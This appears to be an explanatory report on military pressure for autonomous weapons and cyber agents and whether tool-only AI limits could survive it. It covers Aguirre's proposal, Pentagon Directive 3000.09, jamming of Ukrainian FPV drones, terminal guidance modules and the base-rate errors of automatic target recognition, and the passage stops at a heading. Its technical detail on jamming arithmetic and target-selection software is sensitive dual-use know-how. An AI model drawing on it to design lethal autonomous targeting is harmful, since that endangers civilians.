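# Military demand for autonomous weapons and cyber systems, and whether tool-only limits on AI can survive it

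## What a tool-only limit forbids and what counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human orders. With most guided weapons today, a person still chooses the target and the machine only does the steering. Armed forces have operational reasons to automate more than steering. Jamming cuts the radio links to their drones, incoming missiles leave a defender seconds to react, a swarm has more members than one operator can steer, submarines are out of reach of continuous remote control, and intruders move through computer networks faster than analysts can follow.

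Some people who worry about the safety of advanced AI have proposed limiting it to tools. Tool AI is AI that is narrow (built for one task or a small family of tasks) or that acts only under a person's direction, rather than a general system that pursues goals by itself. A tool-only limit is any law, treaty, policy or contract term that permits tool AI and forbids more autonomous or more general systems. Whether such a limit can survive military demand depends first on what it forbids, and the proposals differ on this more than their shared use of the word "tool" suggests.

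### What the proposals forbid

The distinction between tools and agents goes back to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. His example, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* retells it, was Google Maps, which uses complex algorithms to plot a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. Karnofsky agreed that a general AI acting as an agent would be dangerous, but he thought it unnecessary to build one. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and its title sums up the standard objection. The owner of a good tool has a standing incentive to let it act on its own answers, because waiting for a person takes time. That incentive is especially strong for a commander under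 fire.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a more detailed proposal. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He reads AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, as three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the greatest dangers come from systems that are high in all three, a combination that only humans have at present.

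Aguirre also gives rough tests for strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots pass this test, but GPT-4 does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope and can do things it wasn't deliberately trained to do. GPT-4 has it, but autonomous vehicles and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best. AlphaFold does, but Aguirre judged that GPT-4 did not.

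Developers could still build systems that lack one of the properties. Aguirre relies mainly on liability. The maker of a system strong in all the properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not it was at fault. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead if the maker showed that the system is "weak" (below expert level at its intended tasks), "narrow" (specifically designed and trained for a fixed and limited scope) or "passive" (hardly able to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification). He would therefore keep self-driving cars under existing regulation, and he would exempt from the stricter liability a capable general system that only answers questions or a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability. Tools can still be dangerous. Aguirre likens them to a chainsaw, and likens systems with all the properties to a pet tiger.

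Aguirre would ban outright only models that use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use, until an international agreement lifts the cap. Below the cap, he would scale government requirements to the number of strong properties a system has. A system with one would face no requirements before training, and before release only those that its risk and use call for. With two, the developer would have to register with a national authority, submit to independent audits and make a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. With all three, the developer would need approval before training, a safety case that guarantees the risk stays below that level, and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre thinks the strict liability would probably keep companies from developing full AGI, with all three properties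 at or above the level of the best humans, until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable.

Tool-only limits come in two forms: a limit on autonomy as such, and a limit on autonomy combined with generality. Driverless cars show the difference. A version of Google Maps that drove the car would cross Karnofsky's line, whereas Aguirre names self-driving cars among the things he would leave alone. Karnofsky was writing about very general systems and did not want to ban cars, but a legislator who applied his test to all systems would ban them. Autonomy and generality can vary separately. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) lists them as distinct dimensions of an AI agent, alongside efficacy and goal complexity, in a scheme taken from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Their scale of generality, set out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), runs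 from agents that specialize in one task to systems that move between domains. Aguirre concedes that the properties are partly linked. Pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and he doubts that anyone can build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

Aguirre's test of three properties would allow a narrow autonomous weapon. But he also asks that any tool remain under meaningful human control, by which he means that people do not delegate key decisions to it, and that any autonomy it has comes with a guarantee: a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. An attack drone that chooses whom to kill seems hard to reconcile with the requirement about key decisions. Aguirre mentions life and death decisions as a case of inappropriate automation and leaves it to existing legal frameworks. On AI in weaponry and command systems, he says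 only that it must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither.

### Who does what in an attack

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, gives exact definitions for weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it, but no revised text had appeared by early October. The directive sorts weapons by how they divide the work between operator and machine. This is easiest to see by following one attack from start to finish, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. A person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, track it, select it for attack, approve the attack, carry out the strike and assess the result.

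| Step | Semi-autonomous weapon | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Person, in the act of selecting | No approval needed; a person can stop the attack | No approval needed; the last human decision is to activate the weapon |
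| Strike | Machine may time the shot and steer itself in | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Either | Either | Either |

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the row for selection. The Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that is "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Assessment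 is not part of any of these definitions.

The semi-autonomous category is broader than a newcomer might expect. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, which an operator cannot direct after launch, even those whose seeker locks on only after launch. These missiles qualify only if the operator's tactics make it as likely as possible that nothing but the selected target is in the seeker's field of search when the seeker switches on. The operator therefore selects the target partly through aim and timing, and if an unexpected vehicle has driven into the area, the missile cannot distinguish it from the selected target.

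A "specific target group" gives the machine still more discretion, because it may choose which target in the group to hit. The department means a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, and rules out a general class or type. An operator who orders a drone to attack any tank of a given model has therefore not selected a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, gives an example in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, the operator has in effect selected an area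 and a kind of vehicle, which is close to what the definition rules out. A longer delay between selection and strike leaves more of the selecting to the machine.

Hardware alone does not decide the category either. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as weapons that can run an entire mission while an operator supervises, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites, the operator in practice makes the final decision to attack or abort, so the same drone serves as a semi-autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy is a clearer case. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them without a person selecting the target. That arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though it is built for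 one narrow task.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most people outside the Pentagon use different terms. Humans are "in the loop" if they must approve each engagement, "on the loop" if they can veto it, and "out of the loop" if they have no part in it after launch. Just Security roughly equates in-the-loop systems with semi-autonomous weapons and on-the-loop systems with operator-supervised ones.

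The phrase "human in the loop" fits borderline cases poorly. A person approves a fire-and-forget missile's engagement but has no part in it after launch, so the same weapon is in the loop by one test and out of it by another. With a specific target group, a person approves the group and the machine picks the victim. The phrase can also refer to the whole process of planning an attack rather than to the weapon. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a revised American targeting doctrine. The doctrine calls current practice human in the loop, meaning that "a human initiates actions", and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but the value of that assurance depends heavily on which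 decisions count as critical. The directive's terms are less open to interpretation because they apply to a single step.

### Autonomy and generality side by side

Military cases differ mainly in autonomy and generality. Aguirre's third property, intelligence, does little to separate them, because any army wants its systems to be competent.

A wire-guided missile, which its operator steers until it hits, has almost no autonomy or generality. A strike drone with lock-on has moderate autonomy, confined to the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies it to the area and marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows that vehicle down even if the radio link fails. A drone that searches a given area and chooses the vehicle itself is much more autonomous but no more general, since it still only finds vehicles and flies into them. A general cyber agent, an AI system instructed to get into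 an enemy network and stay there, is both highly autonomous and highly general. It surveys the network, writes code, tries one route, abandons it for another, and decides what to do with what it finds.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Directive 3000.09 | Limit on autonomy as such | Limit on autonomy joined to generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire-guided missile | Very low | Very low | Outside its scope | Allows | Allows |
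| Lock-on strike drone | Moderate, after a person selects | Very low | Semi-autonomous | Depends on the wording | Allows |
| Drone that selects its own target | High | Very low | Autonomous; as a rule needs senior review | Forbids | Allows |
| General cyber agent | High | High | Outside its scope | Forbids | Forbids |

Whether the lock-on drone is allowed depends on how a limit on autonomy is worded. It is allowed if the pilot's choice of target counts as sufficient direction. A requirement that a person be able to call the weapon off until it strikes would forbid the drone and every fire-and-forget missile, which armed forces have used for decades and have shown no sign of giving up.

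A limit on autonomy combined with generality does not raise this difficulty for drones, though a drone that selects its own targets would still be regulated under Aguirre's tiers. Such a drone is strong in autonomy, and if it recognises vehicles as well as an expert pilot does, it is also strong in intelligence. It would then need registration, audits and a safety case, but developers could still build it.

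The system in the bottom row violates both kinds of tool-only limit most seriously, but the directive does not cover it. The Department of Defense excluded autonomous cyberspace capabilities from the directive, along with mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The directive's categories also do not depend on how general the software is. The closest it comes to a rule about generality is a principle, repeated from the department's ethics code, that AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses". The directive does not clearly cover planning software either. Scale AI, which promotes what it calls agentic warfare, describes AI agents that plan and execute actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders, and Just Security finds it unclear where such a system would belong.

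General models raise a further problem that missiles and drones do not. Aguirre's "passive" exemption covers only systems that stay passive after modest modification, and he notes that engineers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping other software around it. An armed force that buys a general model as an adviser may therefore already have most of what it needs to build an agent.

The effect of military pressure on a tool-only limit has to be judged case by case. A drone that loses its link over a battlefield needs software that can fly the last kilometre without help, but it is far from clear that it needs software that can plan. For jamming, swarms, missile defence, submarines and network intrusions, the analysis needs to establish how far the pressure removes people from selecting and approving targets, and whether narrow software can relieve it or only a general agent can.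 Where narrow autonomy is enough, an army could accept a limit on systems that are both autonomous and general with little disadvantage, but accepting a limit on all autonomy would mean accepting defeat. Where the job requires a general agent, both limits would rule out what the army needs.

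## Radio jamming and the drones that steer their own final approach

The most common strike drone in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot wears goggles showing video from its nose camera. According to War on the Rocks, the usual types carry a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms and explode when they fly into the target. The pilot depends on two radio links, one for sending commands and one for receiving video. Both are especially likely to fail in the last few hundred metres before impact.

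### Why the link fails near the target

Even without jamming, a pilot can lose contact with a drone as it descends. At the frequencies these drones use, radio travels in nearly straight lines, so the ground eventually blocks it. Over perfectly smooth ground, the maximum range between two antennas, called the radio horizon, is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A pilot whose antenna stands on a 4-metre mast can reach a drone at 100 metres' altitude from 49 kilometres away, but a drone 1 metre above the ground from only about 12. Hills, houses and trees shorten these distances a great deal. If the target is 10 kilometres away and a line of 20-metre trees stands a kilometre in front of it, the same pilot loses the drone as it sinks below about 22 metres.

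A jammer adds to this by transmitting strong noise on the frequencies of the link. The drone's receiver can no longer make out the pilot's commands once the noise is too strong relative to them, and engineers express that relation as the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so

J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

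Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, including antenna gain, the boost an antenna provides by concentrating its signal in one direction. The operator is 20 times as far away as the jammer, and signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the noise reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the commands, or 26 decibels stronger. The attack creates this imbalance because the drone moves closer to the jammer and farther from the operator as it approaches.

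| Situation | Operator to drone | Jammer to drone | Jammer power ÷ operator power | J/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone halfway to the target | 5 km | 5 km | 1 | 1 (0 dB) |
| Drone close to the target | 10 km | 500 m | 1 | 400 (26 dB) |
| The same, but the operator transmits with ten times the power | 10 km | 500 m | 1/10 | 40 (16 dB) |
| The same, but a relay drone repeats the commands from 1 km away | 1 km (relay) | 500 m | 1 | 4 (6 dB) |
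| Small portable jammer on the target | 10 km | 250 m | 1/100 | 16 (12 dB) |

A link can survive some excess noise. Many radios, for example, hop between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power over all of them. But signals close to the ground fade faster than the free-space formula predicts, and this weakens the operator's signal over its long path more than the jammer's over its short one.

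The last row of the table shows why soldiers can carry useful jammers. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable devices that jam everything within 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early-2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Russian units also run large jammers on heavy generators that cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. During 2023 jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). By late 2024 they had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, Reuters reported in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively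 deployed in combat*, published in The Christian Science Monitor.

Better radio equipment can also counter jamming. Bondar found that relays extend the link but are not always available or reliable. Older drones from the American company Skydio, which used fixed frequencies, struggled against Russian jamming, whereas Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft with frequency hopping and stronger links, passed a trial against seven jammers at once. Even a perfect link leaves the pilot with a delay, which Bondar puts at two to three seconds, long enough for a truck at 60 kilometres an hour to travel 33 to 50 metres.

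### What a guidance module does

Once a drone has its target in view, it needs little from the pilot except steering, which a small computer can do. The Kyiv company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, one of the best-known terminal guidance modules. It is a camera and a computer board with software, and fits between the rails where an FPV drone's front camera usually sits.

An attack with the module begins like any other, with the pilot flying the drone to the area by hand and searching the video for a target. In the company's demonstration to CSIS, the pilot waited until a moving truck appeared in a zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck and control passed to the module. From then on, one algorithm tracks the target through the video while a neural network keeps refining its outline. Another algorithm turns the target's position in the picture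 into motor commands that keep the drone heading for it. All of this happens on board, so the attack continues if the link drops.

The pilot's role after lock-on varies between products. VGI-9, another widely used system, lets the pilot make small corrections for as long as the link lasts, for instance towards the thinnest armour of a tank. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its module can abort a mission in flight, according to Kyiv Post. VGI-9 also has a "cruise control" for the stretch before the target is in sight. When the on-screen signal readings show jamming, the pilot switches it on and the drone holds its altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

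Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, reported that TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. That is just outside the 200 to 300 metres that a portable jammer covers. By July 2026, The Fourth Law was claiming a range of up to 1,000 metres for the module on the Kolibri drone, against vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour (DroneXL, 2026). A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 15 seconds and 1,000 metres in 30.

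The pilot has to lock onto the target before jamming cuts the link to the drone, so the range at which the module can lock on is important. In June 2025 TAF claimed a range of 500 metres for its module against stationary targets but only 150 metres against moving ones. Because 150 metres is within a typical portable jammer's radius, a pilot attacking a moving vehicle with its own jammer could lose the drone before locking on.

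### How guidance fails

The tracker may lose its target or settle on the wrong object. The clearest example is Russia's Lancet-3, a larger attack drone that had such a mode in late 2023. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a review by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle and then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian developer told the press in May 2025 that such systems had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

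People on foot are harder to recognise than vehicles. Velhan quotes an engineer who called reliable performance "extremely difficult", especially when recognising dismounted troops without advanced optics. Ordinary cameras work less well in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and thermal cameras for night work are expensive. The Fourth Law's night drone with thermal imaging and TFL-1 sells for 48,000 hryvnias, according to Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Vyriy's daytime drone with the same module costs 18,500.

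Decoys can also defeat the module, because if the pilot mistakes a dummy for a tank, it will steer the drone into the dummy. CSIS reports that target-recognition software sometimes detects decoys and camouflage that fool the eye, provided that engineers keep retraining it as the enemy changes methods. Even with a good lock, the aim is only rough. Bondar's interviewees spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss the spot where a hit would destroy it.

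### How much it improves the odds

Defence Matters pointed out that nobody had published independent test data on TFL-1 when it went into mass production in September 2025. Hit-rate figures come from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and only two sets are based on counted attempts.

Velhan reports that all of the first ten trial launches with TFL-1 hit their targets, including some in places that radio could not reach. It also gives the only count from combat. A pilot in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules, later said that about half of the first 20 strikes had succeeded. Ten hits in 20 are statistically compatible with a true rate between about 27 and 73 per cent, so the sample cannot show how much the module improves on a good pilot. It does show that hit rates are higher on a test range than in battle.

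The other count comes from a trial with published rules. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described it in a September 2026 release, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Brave1 is the state's defence technology cluster). Seven companies each had up to three attempts. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven did.

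A maker whose drone hits half the time has an even chance of passing such a test, so any single pass proves little. But six of the seven makers passed, which would happen only about one time in 16 if all seven had a true hit rate of 50 per cent. The modules therefore probably hit more often than not under those conditions, which apparently did not include jamming. A separate Ministry of Defence of Ukraine trial in spring 2026 did include jamming, at distances of up to 25 kilometres, but the ministry said only that certain models had completed the programme. The September result also makes the complaint about cameras at 500 metres outdated, at least for the larger drones in the test.

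Everything else is an estimate. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units without AI guidance hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, that new pilots hit with as few as 10 per cent, and that jamming was the main reason for the low rates. He had no product to sell and was describing current practice, so his baseline is fairly credible. His figure of about 80 per cent for AI-guided drones was a prediction. CSIS estimates that guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Several interviewees from different military bodies and companies agreed on those numbers, but they use or sell the technology, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a log of launches. Bondar also heard that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, which is what the percentages imply. The size of the improvement depends heavily on her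 baseline. She says skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and compared with them, the same guided drones would be about twice as likely to hit.

The figure that is hardest to check comes from The Fourth Law itself. Its chief executive told Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, that the company's module raises effectiveness two- to four-fold for 10 per cent more cost. A unit that already hits more than a quarter of the time cannot improve four-fold. The cost claim also looks low. Velhan gives the module's price as $50 to $100, and the Vyriy drone that carries it costs $448 including the module, so the module adds 13 to 29 per cent to the price of the rest of the drone.

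The dispute over the exact factor hardly matters to a buyer. At those prices, guidance lowers the cost of each hit if it raises the hit rate by a third, say from 30 to 40 per cent, and every estimate above shows a larger increase. Some targets also cannot be hit without guidance. A pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it.

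### How widely armies use it

The sceptics were right about scale in June 2025, when ISW concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale and quoted a manufacturer who called the technology "raw". In 2024 Ukraine had bought nearly 2 million drones, of which 10,000, about half of one per cent, had AI guidance. One software company, NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters that it had sold over 15,000 units by that November, so the true number was probably higher, but it was still a tiny share of the total.

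Forecasts were much higher than purchases. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In September 2025, The Fourth Law's chief executive expected most drones at the front to have similar systems within six to nine months.

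A year later the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine still said that the technology needed scaling up, although it reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. It gave no starting number, so the rise could mean hundreds of strikes or tens of thousands. Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and over 200 companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Smith's *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (2026) reported in April that another model with TFL-1 had obtained the official coding that allows bulk purchase. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, counted over 304,000 drone missions in a single month, according to Censor.NET's *Drones account for about 60% of all strikes on enemy targets*. All the AI drones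 that Ukraine is known to have ordered in 2024 would have covered about 3 per cent of them.

### The cable that needs no AI

While guidance software was still unreliable, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which unspool a thin glass cable that carries commands and video. Because the link uses no radio, it can't be jammed or detected by direction finders, and the pilot can see and steer until impact. Weapons that trail a wire are decades old, and ISW attributes the success of the fibre-optic version partly to its simplicity, which made it easy to mass-produce.

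Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones from 2022 but found them hard to scale up, and Russia raised production from November 2024, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Russian models usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports mention 50 or even 65. Because the cable does not need a line of sight, the drone can fly just above the ground, along trenches and streets and into buildings, where a radio-controlled drone would lose line of sight.

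The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and the spool uses lifting power that could have carried explosives. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the use of these drones in 2025 as massive, but it is hard to establish reliably what share of all strike drones they make up.

Defenders had to go back to physical means. They shoot at the drones, put up barriers and launch small interceptor drones to destroy them in flight. After an attack, the cable left on the ground can also lead enemy troops to the operator's launch site, according to Kyiv Post.

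### Strikes far behind the front

Longer range does not necessarily require more autonomy in choosing targets. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine took FPV drones deep into Russia in containers and launched them at strategic bombers. Kyiv Post wrote that the attack decimated Russia's bomber fleet and that Ukraine had reportedly trained AI for it. That is thin evidence of how much of the flying the software did. If it steered the final approach, the task was relatively easy, since parked bombers are large and stand still. Ukrainian planners had chosen the airfields long before any drone took off, and the containers dealt with the distance by moving the launch point close to the targets.

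Ukraine's long-range drones automate the journey instead. They have to cross a strip of jamming 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. According to CSIS, an onboard computer keeps them on a route of usually more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data. One such drone, the Lyutyi, is reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. An operator told Bondar that he receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages for a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. People mostly fly the final approach by hand, and officials would not explain how they keep the control link at that distance.

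### How much autonomy jamming requires

Jamming near the target removes the human from only a small part of the attack. The pilot still does everything up to and including choosing the target, and software then tracks it and steers the drone for 15 to 30 seconds. Because the pilot chooses the target, the drone stays in the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike.

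The software is also narrow. Bondar found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips. According to the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, such a system compares the camera's image with stored examples and adjusts the flight to match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. This task involves no planning, so a general model that could plan would only add cost and weight. An army could therefore accept a ban on systems that are both autonomous and general without losing anything it needs against jammers.

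A ban on all autonomy after launch would sacrifice more military capability, but less than one might expect, because fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a cable, would comply with it. An army could still use them to strike through jamming at 10 to 25 kilometres, and the pilot could call off the attack until the last moment. But these drones are slower and heavier, and the army could no longer hit targets beyond the cable's reach that self-guiding drones can hit.

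Developers are already automating more than they need to overcome jamming near the target. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes the newer AURA AI module, which marks possible targets with rectangles, including some that the pilot might have missed, and attacks after the pilot confirms. A person still selects the target, but from options the software has marked. Mex told Reuters that his system was trained to recognize cars and motorcycles and adjusts to the vehicle when he places the mark, so the software has a small influence on exactly what it attacks. The Fourth Law's road map runs from lock-on through automatic bombing and automatic targeting to drones that take off, strike and return without a pilot. The company can update its software in minutes, so inspecting the hardware alone could not enforce a limit that allows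 lock-on but forbids the later steps.

The case for more autonomy is stronger where jamming reaches far in front of the target. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so crews struggled to keep the link from launch onward, according to ISW. A lock-on module doesn't help a pilot who never sees a target. Cruise control helps if the drone leaves the jamming with enough flight time for the pilot to search, and a cable helps if the target is within its reach. When neither works, the remaining option is a drone that searches for targets itself, as the Russian V2U reportedly does. An expert interviewed by UNN thinks the operator will still be involved even then, guiding the drone to the right area before contact breaks. He warned that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight without a pilot could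 bring the drone down on friendly troops or civilians.

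## Drones that choose their own targets

A drone that selects its own target starts working automatically earlier than one with terminal guidance, which waits until a pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen. Its operators give it an area and one or more classes of object, such as tanks or artillery, and launch it. The drone searches the area, classifies what it sees, ranks the candidates and strikes one without anyone having looked at that particular object first. Before launch, people still decide in general terms where the drone may search, for how long and for what. This is called pre-delegation.

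### From image to strike

The underlying technology is automatic target recognition, which is older than current AI. CSIS divides it into detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. A drone that attacks without approval also needs something to turn a classification into an attack, so the chain has five parts:

1. A sensor, usually a daylight or thermal camera, supplies the data.
2. A detector finds the parts of the picture that might contain an object of interest.
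3. A classifier gives each object a label from a fixed list, such as "tank" or "truck", and a score between 0 and 1.
4. A confidence threshold discards every object whose score is too low.
5. A strike rule picks among the objects that remain, for instance by putting air defences before trucks and ignoring anything outside a set boundary.

The drone then tracks the chosen object and steers into it, as a lock-on drone does. One neural network often does both detection and classification. The Russian V2U attack drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available network of this kind, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times out of ten, and a network can give a high score to the wrong object when the scene differs from its training pictures.

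The Ukrainian ZIR kit, a computer and camera about the size of a bar of soap, detects targets and locks onto them from 1 kilometre away. CSIS lists infantry, tanks, artillery, civilian cars and minivans among the things its software can identify. These labels reveal little about the weapon, because a network needs a label for civilian cars to avoid them but could use the same label to attack them. The strike rule, which can be a few lines of configuration, determines which it does.

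### Where recognition fails

Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions and hide the real ones under camouflage. CSIS found that these deceptions and dense towns confuse both recognition software and human operators. A drone that attacks a decoy is wasted, and one that overlooks a camouflaged gun misses an opportunity, but mistaking civilians or their vehicles for military targets is more serious.

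Armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise because they look so different from civilian vehicles. But Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that Russian and Ukrainian troops do much of their travelling to and from the front in civilian vehicles. A drone could hardly identify these as military without seeing soldiers in uniform get in. More training pictures of vans would not help much, since soldiers and civilians can drive the same model.

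With people, it is often harder to tell what they are doing than what they look like. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that software can compute probabilities in such a scene but cannot judge it. He writes that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others treat these gaps as temporary and expect more data and computing power to close them.

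Ramos's experience supports both sides. In 2009 he authorised fire after his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio all pointed to the same place, and two of his own men were wounded. He accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have prevented the mistake, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision. His essay doesn't show that people make fewer errors than machines, which would require comparing the two on the same scenes.

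### Why a good classifier can be wrong half the time

Many of an accurate classifier's alarms will be false when valid targets are rare. Suppose a drone is searching for military vehicles, which make up one in 50 of the vehicles in the area. Its software recognises 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it correctly flags 190 of the 200 military ones and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 others, so 51 per cent of its alarms are wrong.

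In general, if *p* is the share of valid targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same software performs very differently from one area to another:

| Valid targets among vehicles in the area | Correct alarms per 10,000 vehicles | False alarms per 10,000 vehicles | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
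| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 1 in 50 | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| 1 in 500 | 19 | 200 | 91% |

If a drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, these shares determine what it is likely to strike. If it passes 50 vehicles in an area where one in 50 is a valid target, it has about a 42 per cent chance of hitting a valid target, a 44 per cent chance of hitting something else and a 14 per cent chance of attacking nothing.

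If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent and detection to 70 per cent, only 12 per cent of alarms would be wrong, but the drone would miss three valid targets in ten. A human check can help more. At the original threshold, an operator who approved 95 per cent of the correct alarms and only 10 per cent of the false ones would cut the share of wrong strikes to about 10 per cent without missing many more targets. That assumes the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is doubtful when both rely on the same blurred picture of a van.

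The table also shows that choosing the search area is a large part of choosing the target. Close to the trenches, where few civilians still drive, a search drone could be fairly accurate. Further back, the same software does worse because there is more civilian traffic, but a search drone is most useful there because a pilot's link is least likely to reach. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes the V2U searching up to 60 kilometres behind the front for vehicles that match stored pictures of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences.

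### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

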